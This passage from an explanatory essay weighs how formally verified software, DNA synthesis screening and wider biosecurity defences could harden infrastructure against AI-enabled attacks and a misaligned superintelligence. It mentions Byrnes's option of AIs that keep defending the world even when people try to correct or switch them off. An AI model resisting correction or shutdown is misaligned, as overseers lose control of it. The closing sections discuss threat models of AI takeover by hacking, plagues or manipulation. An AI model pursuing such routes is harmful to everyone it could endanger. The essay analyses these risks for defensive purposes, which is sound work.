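On 26 and 27 July 2026, attackers hit more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. *Minnesota IT officials disclose ‘coordinated cyberattack’* (Vicens, 2026) reported that the state knew of no city asking residents to change how they used their water, but the attacks did have physical effects. According to the trade publication IIoT World, the attackers changed the addresses and passwords of internet-exposed controllers so that operators could no longer monitor or control their equipment, and the FBI reported loss of pressure and flooding. *Minnesota water systems hit in cyberattacks said to reach seven states* (Shea, 2026) reported that the attacks also reached six other states.

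The cyberattacks on Minnesota water systems resembled earlier intrusions that officials had attributed to Iran-linked hackers, but authorities were still looking for the source on 30 July, according to the Associated Press' *Cyberattacks on Minnesota water systems investigated as officials warn about Iranian hackers* (2026).

It is unclear from these accounts whether the attackers used a flaw in the controllers' software. If they did, verified software might have stopped them. But attackers don't need a flaw if a controller accepts commands from anyone who can reach it or has guessed its password. The controller can change its own password at their request, as its specification requires, so a proof that its code meets the specification would not prevent this attack.

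A verified firewall in front of each controller could have helped in either case if the water utility had installed it, set it up correctly and closed every other route in. An ordinary firewall might have done the same, but a verified one is better protected against attacks on the firewall itself. According to IIoT World, Volt Typhoon, a hacking campaign against American infrastructure, probably got in through a commercial firewall. A proof can rule out attacks that exploit a bug in how the firewall handles a message, but not attacks that use an administrator's stolen password.

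Wrong settings are another problem, because even a verified firewall would enforce a mistaken rule. Ranathunga, Roughan and colleagues (2019) observe in *ForestFirewalls* that engineers often configure firewalls by hand and inevitably make mistakes, which can be catastrophic in the networks that control power and water. The WireGuard example in ARIA's call would remove some of these mistakes by deriving the settings from a written policy, though people would still have to keep the policy up to date.

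A new firewall does not remove malware that is already inside a system. Carnegie Mellon warns that China has placed malware in ageing American infrastructure for later sabotage. A firewall might cut that malware off from the people who control it, but it could not stop malware set to act on a certain date. Proof can help more with software that has not yet been installed. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Fo'c'sle* project showed that it is feasible to send a software update with a logical proof of its behaviour, which an energy control device could check before installing the update. The device would reject a tampered update, even one from the usual supplier, as long as the tampering broke the property that the proof covers.

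### Adding AI to old systems

Utilities are meanwhile adding new points of attack. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, December 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, compares the present rush to use AI in infrastructure with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. They have struggled with the resulting threats ever since. The paper warns that a failure of an AI control system could cut off electricity or water, and that as AI replaces staff, people will have fewer chances to step in while something is going wrong.

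A monitor and a backup controller would guard against some of those failures, but an intruder who takes over the main controller may also take over a backup that runs on the same computer. Staff who can still open a valve by hand are also a backup, and a certificate can't replace them once they have gone. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint*, an initiative on protecting essential services, expects that effective solutions will often come from outside cybersecurity. The town with the water tank, for example, could fit an overflow pipe, which would carry excess water away safely even if an intruder controlled the pump, the sensor and the program.

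## What can proof contribute to biosecurity?

A proof about biology has much less to build on than a proof about the power grid, which engineers can describe with equations, because biologists have no equation that predicts from a molecule's structure the harm it would do to a person. But many of the machines that a biological attacker would need are computers with pumps and motors attached, so the methods that worked for drones and kernels also apply to them.

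### What each gatekeeper would have to prove

Tegmark and Omohundro's scenario, in which terrorists use AI to make and spread a deadly virus, comes from a survey of AI risks by the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. They demand proofs from design software, chips, synthesisers and drones. They also want social media accounts to prove that a human is behind them, because the terrorists would use AIs to spread their message too. They describe most of these as proofs of safety, but each stage involves two different requirements.

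| Gatekeeper | What people could specify exactly | What the plan also needs |
|---|---|---|
| AI that designs molecules | It releases a design only after a screener has approved it | The design is harmless to people |
| DNA synthesiser | It makes only sequences that an approved screener has signed | The signed sequence is harmless to people |
| AI chip | It runs only programs with a valid certificate | A certified program never helps an attacker |
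| Drone | It flies only routes that an authority has signed | The cargo is harmless |
| Social media account | It posts only with a credential issued to one person | That person isn't posting for an AI |

Programmers can write requirements about signatures, certificates and routes and try to prove that a machine meets them, because these things can be defined exactly, unlike harm to people. Tegmark and Omohundro compare their plan to drug approval, in which a company has to satisfy government experts that a drug is safe before selling it. That comparison weakens their case in biosecurity. Drug companies run trials on people because nobody can calculate from a molecule's structure everything it will do in the body, and some approved drugs still turn out to be harmful.

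### A synthesiser that runs only signed jobs

A benchtop synthesiser makes DNA to order inside the user's own laboratory. Its specification might read:

*The machine makes a sequence only if an approved screener has signed exactly that sequence.*

A DNA synthesizer could refuse a hundred unsigned test jobs and still have a flaw that lets an unsigned sequence through. Suppose its program checks the signature and then reads the sequence from memory a second time to start the synthesis. Another program on the same machine could change the sequence between the two reads. Anyone trying to prove that the machine synthesizes only signed sequences would get stuck, because nothing guarantees that the two reads agree. The fix is to read the sequence once, into memory that no other program can write to, which is the kind of separation the seL4 kernel provides. The checking program would probably be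 much smaller than the xv6 kernel, so a proof looks feasible with present methods.

Engineers could also prove that screening software meets its specification, for instance that it flags every order matching an entry on a given list. Such a proof would rule out bugs that skip the last entry or let an order through when the program crashes. It would not show that the list is complete.

These proofs would still assume that nobody has stolen the screener's signing key or rebuilt the machine. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that some sites should destroy their dangerous biological material when an intruder breaks in, much as some chips erase their keys when tampered with. They also say engineers still need a way to limit the error between the mathematical description of devices such as DNA synthesisers and the real machines.

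### Why "harmless to people" needs a model of biology

Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require a world model that predicts which protein the DNA encodes, what shape the protein takes, what it does inside a human cell, and how the rest of the body reacts. For a virus, the model would also have to predict how the infection spreads from person to person. The genetic code largely determines which protein a sequence encodes, and AI is now good at predicting the shapes of many proteins. The later predictions are far less reliable, and an error in any of them could make a dangerous sequence look safe.

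The requirement that a substance be "harmless" is also hard to write. Peanut protein is food for most people but can kill a few. Insulin keeps diabetics alive, but too much of it can kill. A specification of "harmless" would therefore have to include the dose, the person exposed, and the route of exposure.

A gatekeeper that required proof of harmlessness would currently refuse nearly everything, including vaccines. People could instead give it a list of sequences they consider safe, which is an exact requirement, but biologists spend much of their time making sequences that are on no list. Some legitimate work also requires dangerous sequences. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* notes that researchers often need material derived from dangerous pathogens for purposes such as vaccines and diagnostics. To judge such an order, the gatekeeper would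 need to know who wants the material and why, and that information can't come from a model of biology.

### How suppliers screen orders

Most laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order. Many of these companies use software to compare each ordered sequence with a database of sequences from regulated pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a match, staff check that the customer has a legitimate reason to want the sequence. According to *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*, recent national and international guidance agrees that suppliers should verify every customer's identity and investigate further when an order contains a sequence of concern.

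The customer check matters because real threats are rare. Suppose a supplier receives a million orders, one of them malicious, and its software wrongly flags one harmless order in a hundred. Staff then have about 10,000 flagged orders to examine, and at most one of them is malicious. Better software would wrongly flag fewer orders, but somebody would still have to judge the customers. One estimate puts the cost of legitimacy checks at £0.95 per gene-length order, and cost is a major reason many suppliers don't screen.

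James Diggans, head of biosecurity at the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience, says the company has referred orders to the police fewer than five times in ten years. He told NPR, in WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, that the number of people really trying to misuse DNA may be "very close to zero". A supplier can count only the suspicious orders it notices, so the true number could be higher. His figures also describe human customers, so they are weak evidence of what a hostile AI would try.

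### When AI redesigns a dangerous protein

Comparing sequences detects a dangerous protein only if its sequence resembles that of a known one. AI software can now design a protein that has a similar shape to a natural one, and perhaps the same function, but a rather different sequence.

Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, tested whether suppliers' screening software could detect harmful proteins that had been redesigned with AI. They used open-source design software to create about 76,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. The screening tools flagged nearly all of the original proteins but missed many of the redesigned ones. The researchers, several of whom work for suppliers or the makers of screening tools, then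 developed and deployed patches. The patched tools caught far more of the variants most likely to work, but still missed about 3 percent of them.

Nobody knows how many of the missed 3 percent of variants would do any harm, because the researchers worked entirely on computers and made none of the proteins. The figure therefore doesn't measure an attacker's chance of success. An attacker needs only one variant that works and would not choose at random, so the researchers restricted access to their data, and a non-profit decides who has a legitimate need to see it. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, welcomed the study but asked which vulnerabilities nobody knows about yet. Patching can't identify those, because a patch covers only a weakness that somebody has found.

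Later evidence is somewhat reassuring for now. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (July 2026), Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues gave patched tools a harder test and concluded that they work against widely used design software. They also cite laboratory experiments with harmless proteins, which suggest that it is difficult to use current design software to change a protein enough to escape the patched tools while keeping it functional. But if design software becomes able to make working proteins that hardly resemble natural ones, tools that compare sequences will stop being useful.

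Screening would then have to predict what a sequence does. *Beyond sequence similarity* argues that this is feasible for proteins, because physics and chemistry allow only a small share of possible sequences to work, and a model can learn those constraints. It proposes starting with toxins, which are the easiest case, and moving on to more complicated functions. No supplier can use such software yet, and when one can, the software will be a trained model that is right most of the time, like the trained simulators that Dalrymple and colleagues rank among the weaker world models. Proving that the screener applies the model correctly would be comparatively easy, but it would not prevent the model's own mistakes.

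Google DeepMind has tried a different approach, watermarking proteins that AI has designed. *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the proof of concept. A supplier that finds the mark learns where the design came from, which might help it process the order faster. The mark doesn't show that the protein is harmless, and a missing mark shows very little, since natural proteins have none and an attacker could use design software that doesn't add one.

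Screening also depends more on secrecy than proof does. The attackers in the HACMS tests had the drone's full source code and still failed, since knowing how a correct program works doesn't help anyone break it, but a screener's gaps have to stay hidden. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets goals for 2030, including that more than 80 percent of suppliers screen both orders and customers. Up to a fifth might still not screen both, so another goal is that an attacker can't easily find out which suppliers would let an order through.

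### Who has to screen?

For decades DNA screening was largely voluntary. In June 2026 researchers, security experts and former White House officials called for it to be a legal duty in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), and on 5 November the White House issued a national policy that partly meets that demand. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. The suppliers must use a screener that NIST has verified, check who their customers are, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

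New benchtop synthesisers must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. This rule comes close to the gatekeeper that Tegmark and Omohundro had in mind, although "verified" has a weaker meaning here than in mathematics. NIST will set standards and test the screeners, partly by attacking them, but the policy as NTI describes it does not require a proof. The rule is exact enough that a manufacturer could still supply a proof that its synthesiser follows it.

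The policy has large gaps:

- It does not cover privately funded buyers. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding.
- It does not cover synthesisers already in use. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy them back or exchange them but doesn't require it, as Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out in a Chinese news report, 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*.
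- NIST has a great deal to do in under a year, and its funding for the work is uncertain.

Congress has two bipartisan bills that could extend screening to the whole American market, and NTI wants it to merge them into one law.

Britain published screening guidance in October 2024 that applies to every supplier and user in the country, including the makers of benchtop machines. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* describes it as similar to the American rules of the time, with identity checks on every order and a request every 18 months for customers to update their details. It is broader than the new American policy but, as guidance, has less force. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would make screening compulsory across the EU. An international standard was published in 2024, but *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid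 synthesis screening* notes that countries don't have to adopt it and that some have no screening rules.

This unevenness weakens the scenario's chain of barriers more than any flaw in the software would. A proved synthesiser protects only against misuse of that synthesiser, so it does not stop an attacker who can buy from a company in a country without rules or use a machine made before the rules. Gronvall adds that there are many ways to alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch.

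### How much has AI helped beginners so far?

The largest public experiment on this question found little effect, though it tested models that are now old. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together simulated making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

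| Result | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 76 | 77 |
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Neither difference is statistically significant. There were only nine successes in total, so the experiment could have missed a fairly large effect on the core tasks. Pooling all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. So AI probably helped a little, and a very large benefit is unlikely for these models and these users.

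The reasons for the small effect may not last. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes. In computer security, models went from losing to winning against much harder targets within months in 2026, so a result from mid-2025 would have been a poor predictor of their later performance. The trial also tested beginners with a chatbot, so it doesn't show what an expert could do with the same chatbot, or what a misaligned superintelligence could do by directing skilled people who don't know what they are working on.

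### Defences that work on an unknown agent

Screening is meant to stop an attacker from obtaining a biological agent. If that fails, or if the agent comes from nature, other defences have to limit the damage, and most of them need no proof. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats prevention as one task alongside detection, attribution, response and resilience. Gronvall also calls screening one tool among many and wants more money for vaccines and hospitals.

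A capable adversary would presumably choose an agent that is not on any list. Defences therefore differ most in how much they require people to know about the agent.

| Defence | Do defenders need to know the agent? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| DNA synthesis screening | Yes, or a close relative | Covers only orders that pass through a screener |
| Testing wastewater for listed pathogens | Yes | Misses anything not on the list |
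| Sequencing all genetic material in wastewater or air | No | Somebody has to notice that an unfamiliar sequence is spreading |
| Respirators and air filters | No | People need them in advance, and they protect only against what is in the air |
| Germicidal ultraviolet light | No | Protects only the rooms that have it |
| Vaccines | Yes | Take months to develop, make and deliver |

Respirators and filters catch particles regardless of what the particles contain, and germicidal light damages the genetic material that every virus and bacterium depends on. Neither method requires a definition of "harmful", so both avoid the problem that prevents us from proving that a genetic sequence is safe.

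Cleaner air and respirators don't have to be perfect to stop an outbreak. Suppose each infected person infects three others. If cleaner air halves the spread and respirators halve it again, each person infects 0.75 others on average, and the outbreak dies out. An adversary could release the agent in many places at once, but that changes only the number of people infected at the start. If that number is 1,000, about 4,000 people will have caught it by the end. A partly correct proof doesn't offer a similar benefit, because a gatekeeper that lets half of all dangerous orders through hardly slows a determined buyer.

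Vaccines depend on this extra time. In 2020, Western countries authorised their first Covid-19 vaccines about 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published, and governments and vaccine developers have since set a target of 100 days. If infections doubled every three days without slowing, one case would become more than 8 billion in 99 days. If other measures lengthened the doubling time to ten days, there would be only about 1,000 after 100 days. Real outbreaks slow down as people become immune or stay at home, but even a fast vaccine needs other measures to hold the outbreak back first. AI may shorten the wait. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* reports that some groups have already designed proteins that bind to influenza and the Covid-19 virus, which could lead to treatments, and that designed proteins could also help capture an agent for a laboratory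 to identify.

These defences are incomplete in most places. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) describes the American system as structurally unable to detect and respond to certain kinds of threat. Few people keep a good respirator at home. A capable adversary could also undermine the defences by persuading people not to wear respirators or by hacking the computers that collect the monitoring data.

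Proof can help against that last attack. A network that samples wastewater in a thousand towns has to deliver its readings to the people who raise the alarm, and a specification could require that *a reading reaches them only if a registered laboratory sent it and nobody altered it on the way*. This is almost the same requirement as for the firewall at the pumping station, and engineers could prove it without knowing any biology. A biologist would still have to decide whether an unfamiliar sequence in one of those readings is worth an alarm.

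## How does hardening relate to defensive technology development?

Defensive technology development is the strategy of deliberately advancing technologies that protect ahead of those that help attackers. People who promote air filters, verified firewalls and DNA screening often share this strategy, though the technologies themselves have little in common. Hardening infrastructure with verified AI is an unusually demanding version of the strategy.

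### Choosing what comes first

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development" in 2002, according to Nielsen (2024). Bostrom wants humanity to slow the technologies that could destroy it and speed up those that make it safer. He also conjectures that, as long as research continues, somebody will eventually develop every important possible capability. If so, a ban can only delay a dangerous technology, but people can still influence what protections they have when it arrives. As Sandberg points out in *Differential Technology Development*, people could have invented vaccines before they began long sea voyages, and the New World would then have escaped massive pandemics.

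Bostrom's test is whether a technology raises or lowers existential risk, the risk of human extinction or permanent collapse. People are often bad at predicting such effects. Sandberg recalls that Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. Soviet censors saw no military use for Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that don't reflect radar, so they let him publish it, and American engineers then used it in designing a stealth bomber.

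Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, ask the narrower question of whether a technology reduces a specific risk that another technology creates. They propose advancing three kinds of technology that do, and delaying or halting those that increase the risk. They renamed the approach in *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024). Sandberg, a co-author, defines the three kinds, and the plan to harden infrastructure includes examples of each.

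| Kind of technology | How it reduces the risk | Example from hardening |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | It changes the risky technology | A DNA synthesiser that runs only signed jobs |
| Defensive | It leaves the risky technology as it is | A verified firewall in front of a pump controller |
| Substitute | It gives the same benefit with less risk | Ordinary code with a proof, in place of a neural network |

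People who want protection can install a defensive technology themselves, whereas a safety technology has to be inside the dangerous machine, whose owner may not want it. A waterworks can buy a firewall without asking anyone, but a rule about synthesisers works only if it covers the ones attackers would use.

Sandberg gives another reason to favour protective technologies. A useful defence needs only one funder to recognise its value, whereas a dangerous organism can cause disaster if just one of many laboratories misjudges the risk and releases it. If each of 100 funders independently has a 5 percent chance of recognising that a project is worth paying for, the chance that at least one of them pays is more than 99 percent.

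Sandberg thinks the strategy works best when a protective technology acts directly on the problem and builds on something that already exists. His clearest example is quantum-resistant encryption, which engineers can install before anyone has a quantum computer large enough to break current systems. He expects less success with general-purpose technologies, because their effects are varied and hard to predict.

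AI is a general-purpose technology, which limits anyone's ability to develop its defensive uses before its offensive ones. The same model can write proofs and build attacks, so a developer can't invent the proof-writing tool this year and the attack tool five years later. Developers can still decide who gets the model first, as Anthropic did when it gave defenders early access through Project Glasswing. Defenders then have to repair their systems before attackers get an equally strong model, and they have had only months to do it.

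### Protection without a protector

Christine Peterson, Mark S. Miller and Allison Duettmann proposed an early version of hardening in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2017). They favored having many people, institutions and AI systems check one another, and they distrusted plans in which one dominant AI, or whoever controls it, keeps everyone else safe. They wanted secure computers as the foundation, because if one actor could break into all the others' computers, the others could no longer hold it in check.

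Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, similarly combined defence and decentralisation under the name d/acc. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential, and "acc" stands for acceleration. Buterin's *My techno-optimism* (2023) describes d/acc as a rebranding of differential technology development with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values.

He argues that people who are easy to attack need a strong protector, who may come to rule them. People can stay free if they can easily defend themselves. Switzerland could give so much power to its cantons partly because mountains made it hard to invade. Technology can have a similar effect. If vaccines arrive faster, for example, governments have less reason to pursue people who spread a disease.

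A technology should therefore help people protect themselves more than it helps them attack others, and it should not give more power to a central authority. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) warns that spreading power widely while attack remains easy risks a catastrophe or a "protector" who takes over for good. If defences depend on central control, people are helpless when the centre itself is the source of the danger. He also rejects slowing technology in general, because whoever cheats gets ahead.

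Buterin counts formal verification as d/acc work because it could make blockchains and the wider world less vulnerable to cyberattack, possibly even by a superintelligent AI. Verified software does well on his second test because a hospital can install it without restricting anyone else, and anyone with a proof checker can confirm the proof without trusting the company that wrote the program.

But d/acc accepts much weaker protection than a proof. In Buterin's imagined pandemic of 2042, air filters have already slowed the virus, so the outbreak ends even though only about 60 percent of people follow the advice on masks and staying at home. Supporters of verified AI want a guarantee that covers every case in the model, because an attacker will look for any case it misses. They can offer that guarantee for a file reader but not for a city's health, so d/acc covers many more kinds of defence.

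The two approaches conflict over Tegmark and Omohundro's AI chips, which need universal compliance and would give great power to whoever sets the conditions for a certificate. A proof can show that a chip enforces those conditions, but it can't prevent a government from adding a condition that shuts out its opponents. Dividing control over the conditions among many people, as Tegmark and Omohundro suggest, would reduce this danger but not remove it.

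### A tool for both sides

An AI that proves software correct should help defenders more than attackers, by Buterin's first test. Whether it does depends on what happens when a proof fails.

A finished proof helps only the defender, because it shows that a whole class of attacks on the program will not work. A failed proof may help either side, since it can reveal a flaw, such as the missing check in the temperature program. The defender has the advantage with new software, because a company can run the prover in private and release the program only after the proof succeeds. But an attacker can run the same prover on old software, so the defender has to repair any flaw it reveals before the attacker exploits it. If a hospital's infusion pump came from a manufacturer that went out of business ten years ago, only the attacker gains, because the manufacturer is no longer there to repair the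 software.

*Beyond Defensive Technology* asks whether people could build technologies that work only when used for defence. A prover might come close if it revealed its results only to a program's owner. But it would have to know who owns the code, which is difficult for open-source software that anyone may copy, and nobody could enforce the rule on a model that attackers had downloaded.

### When do defenders gain more?

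Better tools for finding flaws can favour attackers at first and defenders later. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, show this with a simple model. A system contains *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, each at random and independently, and the defender closes every flaw it finds. While neither side has found them all, the attacker can expect to hold

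*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

flaws that the defender has missed.

Suppose the system has 100 flaws and both sides improve equally. The middle column below follows from the model. The last column adds an assumption that isn't in the model, that the defender repairs only one in eight of the flaws it finds. That is roughly the share of Anthropic's reports to open-source projects for which Anthropic knew of a patch by November 2026.

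| Flaws each side finds | Left for the attacker if the defender repairs all it finds | Left for the attacker if the defender repairs one in eight |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.9 |
| 50 | 25 | 46.9 |
| 90 | 9 | 79.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 87.5 |

In the middle column, better tools help the attacker until each side finds half the flaws. After that, the attacker finds fewer and fewer flaws that the defender has missed, because the defender has found so many. The defender is still not safe, since an attacker may need only one flaw, and even when each side finds 90, the attacker finds nine that the defender missed.

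In the last column, the number of flaws the attacker can still use never starts to fall. If the defender repairs a share *r* of the flaws it finds, that number peaks when each side finds *N*/(2*r*) flaws. When *r* is one half or less, the peak is at or beyond the total number of flaws in the system, so every improvement in the tools helps the attacker. The real share of repairs may rise as maintainers work through recent reports. But on this calculation, AI that finds flaws will favour defenders in the long run only if they repair more than half of the flaws they find.

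A proof rules out a whole class of flaws at once. When Claude proves that no input can cause a memory error at some entry point, the modelled machine has no such flaws there, so it doesn't matter how hard an attacker searches for one. The attacker's effort still matters for flaws the proof doesn't cover.

Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss two more assumptions that matter for AI. Attackers and defenders who use similar tools may find many of the same flaws, which favours defenders. If both sides always found the same 50 flaws and the defender fixed them, the attacker would have none left instead of 25. The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws. In practice, defenders have to find flaws faster than programmers and their AI assistants create them.

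The pattern depends on the defender being able to cover every point of attack, which is impossible in some kinds of conflict. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor has a 90 percent chance of hitting, then on average one missile gets through in an attack of 10, and ten get through in an attack of 100. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that firing far more interceptors would solve this, because the interceptors would get in one another's way. They leave attacks that use pathogens or deceive people for later research. The hopeful result for software may not extend to people, because a finite program has a finite number of flaws, but nobody can list all the ways to deceive its operator.

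### What Buterin would add against superintelligence

After describing his defences in *My techno-optimism*, Buterin admits that they do not yet deal with superintelligent AI, which he calls "the big elephant in the room". He expects somebody to build it eventually unless a world government can stop every small group with a few GPUs. He also writes that people using tools with their hands could not compete with a mind that thinks a thousand times faster. Both views are close to Yudkowsky's, and Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, is similarly pessimistic about defence.

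Buterin is wary of a pivotal act, however, because he sees no institution that people would trust with so much power. In nine small polls on three online platforms, he asked whether people would prefer one organisation to have a monopoly on advanced AI with a ten-year head start, or a ten-year delay for everyone. Although his respondents are not a typical sample, a majority chose the delay in every poll, whether the organisation was a company, a government or an international body.

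He also doubts that many competing AIs would keep one another in check, as Peterson, Miller and Duettmann hoped. Ethereum's community had to work deliberately to reduce the share of its network running one program, Prysm, from above 70 percent to under 45. With AI, the strongest system might improve itself so quickly that nobody could restore the balance. So far, other developers have stayed close behind the leaders, which is evidence against a runaway leader, but this comparison covers only released models.

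His long-term answer is for people to merge with AI. Developers would first build tools that keep a person involved at each step, then brain-computer interfaces, and perhaps eventually ways to run human minds on computers. This plan is far more speculative than anything in the hardening proposal, and there may not be enough time to carry it out.

Critics in AI safety argued that if superintelligence could arrive within several years, speeding up good technologies is not enough, and governments must also slow dangerous ones. Buterin found this the most compelling objection to his first essay, and he proposed two measures in *d/acc*.

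Buterin would hold users of AI liable for the harm they cause with it, and hold the companies that offer or develop it partly liable. He suggests extending liability to the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over to do catastrophic harm. A laboratory whose DNA synthesiser could be hacked would then have a financial reason to replace it. This would spread hardening without a central authority deciding which software each owner should install. But a small town might be unable to pay for either the damage or the new equipment, and the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter harm that would leave nobody alive to sue.

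If liability were not enough, Buterin would want the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. New industrial AI chips would contain a lock that needs fresh signatures every week from three international bodies. The same signatures would unlock every chip, so the bodies could not exempt one country's military while stopping everyone else. This matters to Buterin because he thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

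The pause switch resembles Tegmark and Omohundro's chips, but it doesn't require anyone to define "safe" or prove that an AI meets the definition. The lock only has to check signatures, and engineers can already prove that a system meets an exact requirement of that kind. But the switch stops harmless programs along with dangerous ones, so governments could use it only in an emergency.

It would also need years of preparation, because chips already in use would have no lock. The amount of AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year. If total capacity grew at that rate and every new industrial chip had the lock, chips without it would still provide 40 percent of capacity after one year and 10 percent after about two and a half years, assuming that nobody retired the old chips early.

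Buterin calls both measures temporary stopgaps, since a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do now. The gap may be shorter for running a finished model, because models that fit on a consumer's graphics card trail the best ones by a year or less. He wants to use the pause to build defences against the ways an AI could take over, by hacking computers, releasing a plague or manipulating people. This hardening would have to make the world safe enough for the pause to end.

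### Who pays for defence?

Defensive software is hard to sell when everyone can copy it. If one bank pays for a file library proved correct and publishes it, its competitors get the same protection for free. Each bank therefore has a reason to wait for another to pay, even if the library is worth far more to them collectively than it costs.

ARIA has turned to societal resilience and is one of the few funders paying specifically for verified defences, through its £20 million call of May 2026. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, announced a $25 billion commitment, but that sum covers health research as well as what it calls AI resilience. Companies also contribute in kind, for example by giving defenders early access to their models.

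Cryptocurrency money has gone mainly to biological defence. Balvi, a fund that began with a windfall of Shiba Inu coins in 2021, pays for open-source work on air filtering, germicidal light, vaccines and early detection of epidemics. Investors are looking for defences that can make a profit. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours has promoted def/acc, a programme from the start-up investor Entrepreneur First.

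Buterin wants a more systematic way to pay for work that has no business model. In his "deep funding" scheme, jurors compare two projects at a time, judging, for example, which of two libraries contributed more to a web browser. AI models compete to predict the answers for all other pairs, and the models that best match the jurors determine how the money is divided. The scheme is meant to reach obscure projects that popularity contests miss. Many of the maintainers who receive AI-written bug reports work on such projects, and paying them for repairs could raise the share of flaws that defenders fix.

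## Would hardened infrastructure stop a misaligned superintelligence?

Suppose this work succeeds, and banks, power stations, waterworks and DNA suppliers run software that provably meets its specifications. Then another developer builds a misaligned superintelligence. The secured systems might be enough if survival requires only that the AI does no irreparable harm. But the AI would look for a way around them, and people would need other defences too, perhaps including AIs of their own.

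### Why good AIs might fail to stop bad ones

Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that even powerful good AIs would fail to protect people from bad ones in many scenarios. Attack may be easier than defence, people may not trust the good AIs, and the defenders may be short of resources. It may also be necessary to prevent the bad AIs from existing. He thinks better cybersecurity, global coordination and a more resilient society are unlikely to solve these problems, which directly challenges the case for hardening infrastructure.

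The remedies he considers feasible are much more drastic:

- forcibly preventing everyone from building AGI;
- using friendly AIs that defend the world even if people try to correct them or switch them off;
- building a massive defence system against all AGIs after one of them has caused a catastrophe.

Byrnes doubts that people would carry these out. Responsible developers would hesitate to use AI so aggressively, it is hard to build an AI that is both safe and powerful enough, and a mistake could itself be disastrous.

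An attacker might have the advantage because it can steal money, forge messages and cause a blackout without anyone's permission. A defender has to keep hospitals supplied with power and persuade governments with different aims to cooperate.

Defenders also have to obey the law. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* considers what operators could lawfully have their AIs do, assuming the AIs reliably do what the operators intend.

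| The defending AI acts as | What it could do | What would hold it back |
|---|---|---|
| A private security company | Defend its clients' systems | It has few powers outside those systems |
| A police force | Stop lawbreakers in its own country | It has to wait until somebody breaks the law |
| An army | Act abroad | It could start a war |
| A secret service | Act covertly at home or abroad | Discovery could also lead to conflict |
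| A government | Anything the constitution allows | Voters may not accept rule by an AI |

A hostile AI might run on rented servers in another country and gain influence entirely by persuading people. A security company could not lawfully switch it off, and the police would have no crime to investigate. The AI's owner might even want it to take over. Lawful defenders have some advantages, such as public credibility and help from the authorities, but these may not make up for the delay caused by acting within the law.

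Hardening avoids part of this problem. A waterworks that installs a verified firewall doesn't have to authorise an AI to attack anyone, and it can rely on a proof checker instead of trusting the AI that wrote the program. Distrust and legal limits are therefore mainly obstacles to using AIs that fight back on people's behalf. Hardening does much less about the possibility that attackers have an advantage over defenders, and it does nothing about the need for prevention.

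### How much do twenty secure systems help?

Suppose a country depends on thirty systems, each with an independent 99 percent chance of getting through a year without a disastrous breach. The chance that all thirty get through the year without one is 0.99<sup>30</sup>, or about 0.74.

Now suppose engineers secure twenty of them so well that each holds with probability 0.9999. The chance that all thirty hold is

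0.9999<sup>20</sup> × 0.99<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.90.

The ten unsecured systems account for about 98 percent of the remaining risk, so even a perfect proof for the other twenty would hardly reduce it.

| Systems | All thirty hold for one year | All thirty hold for ten years |
|---|---|---|
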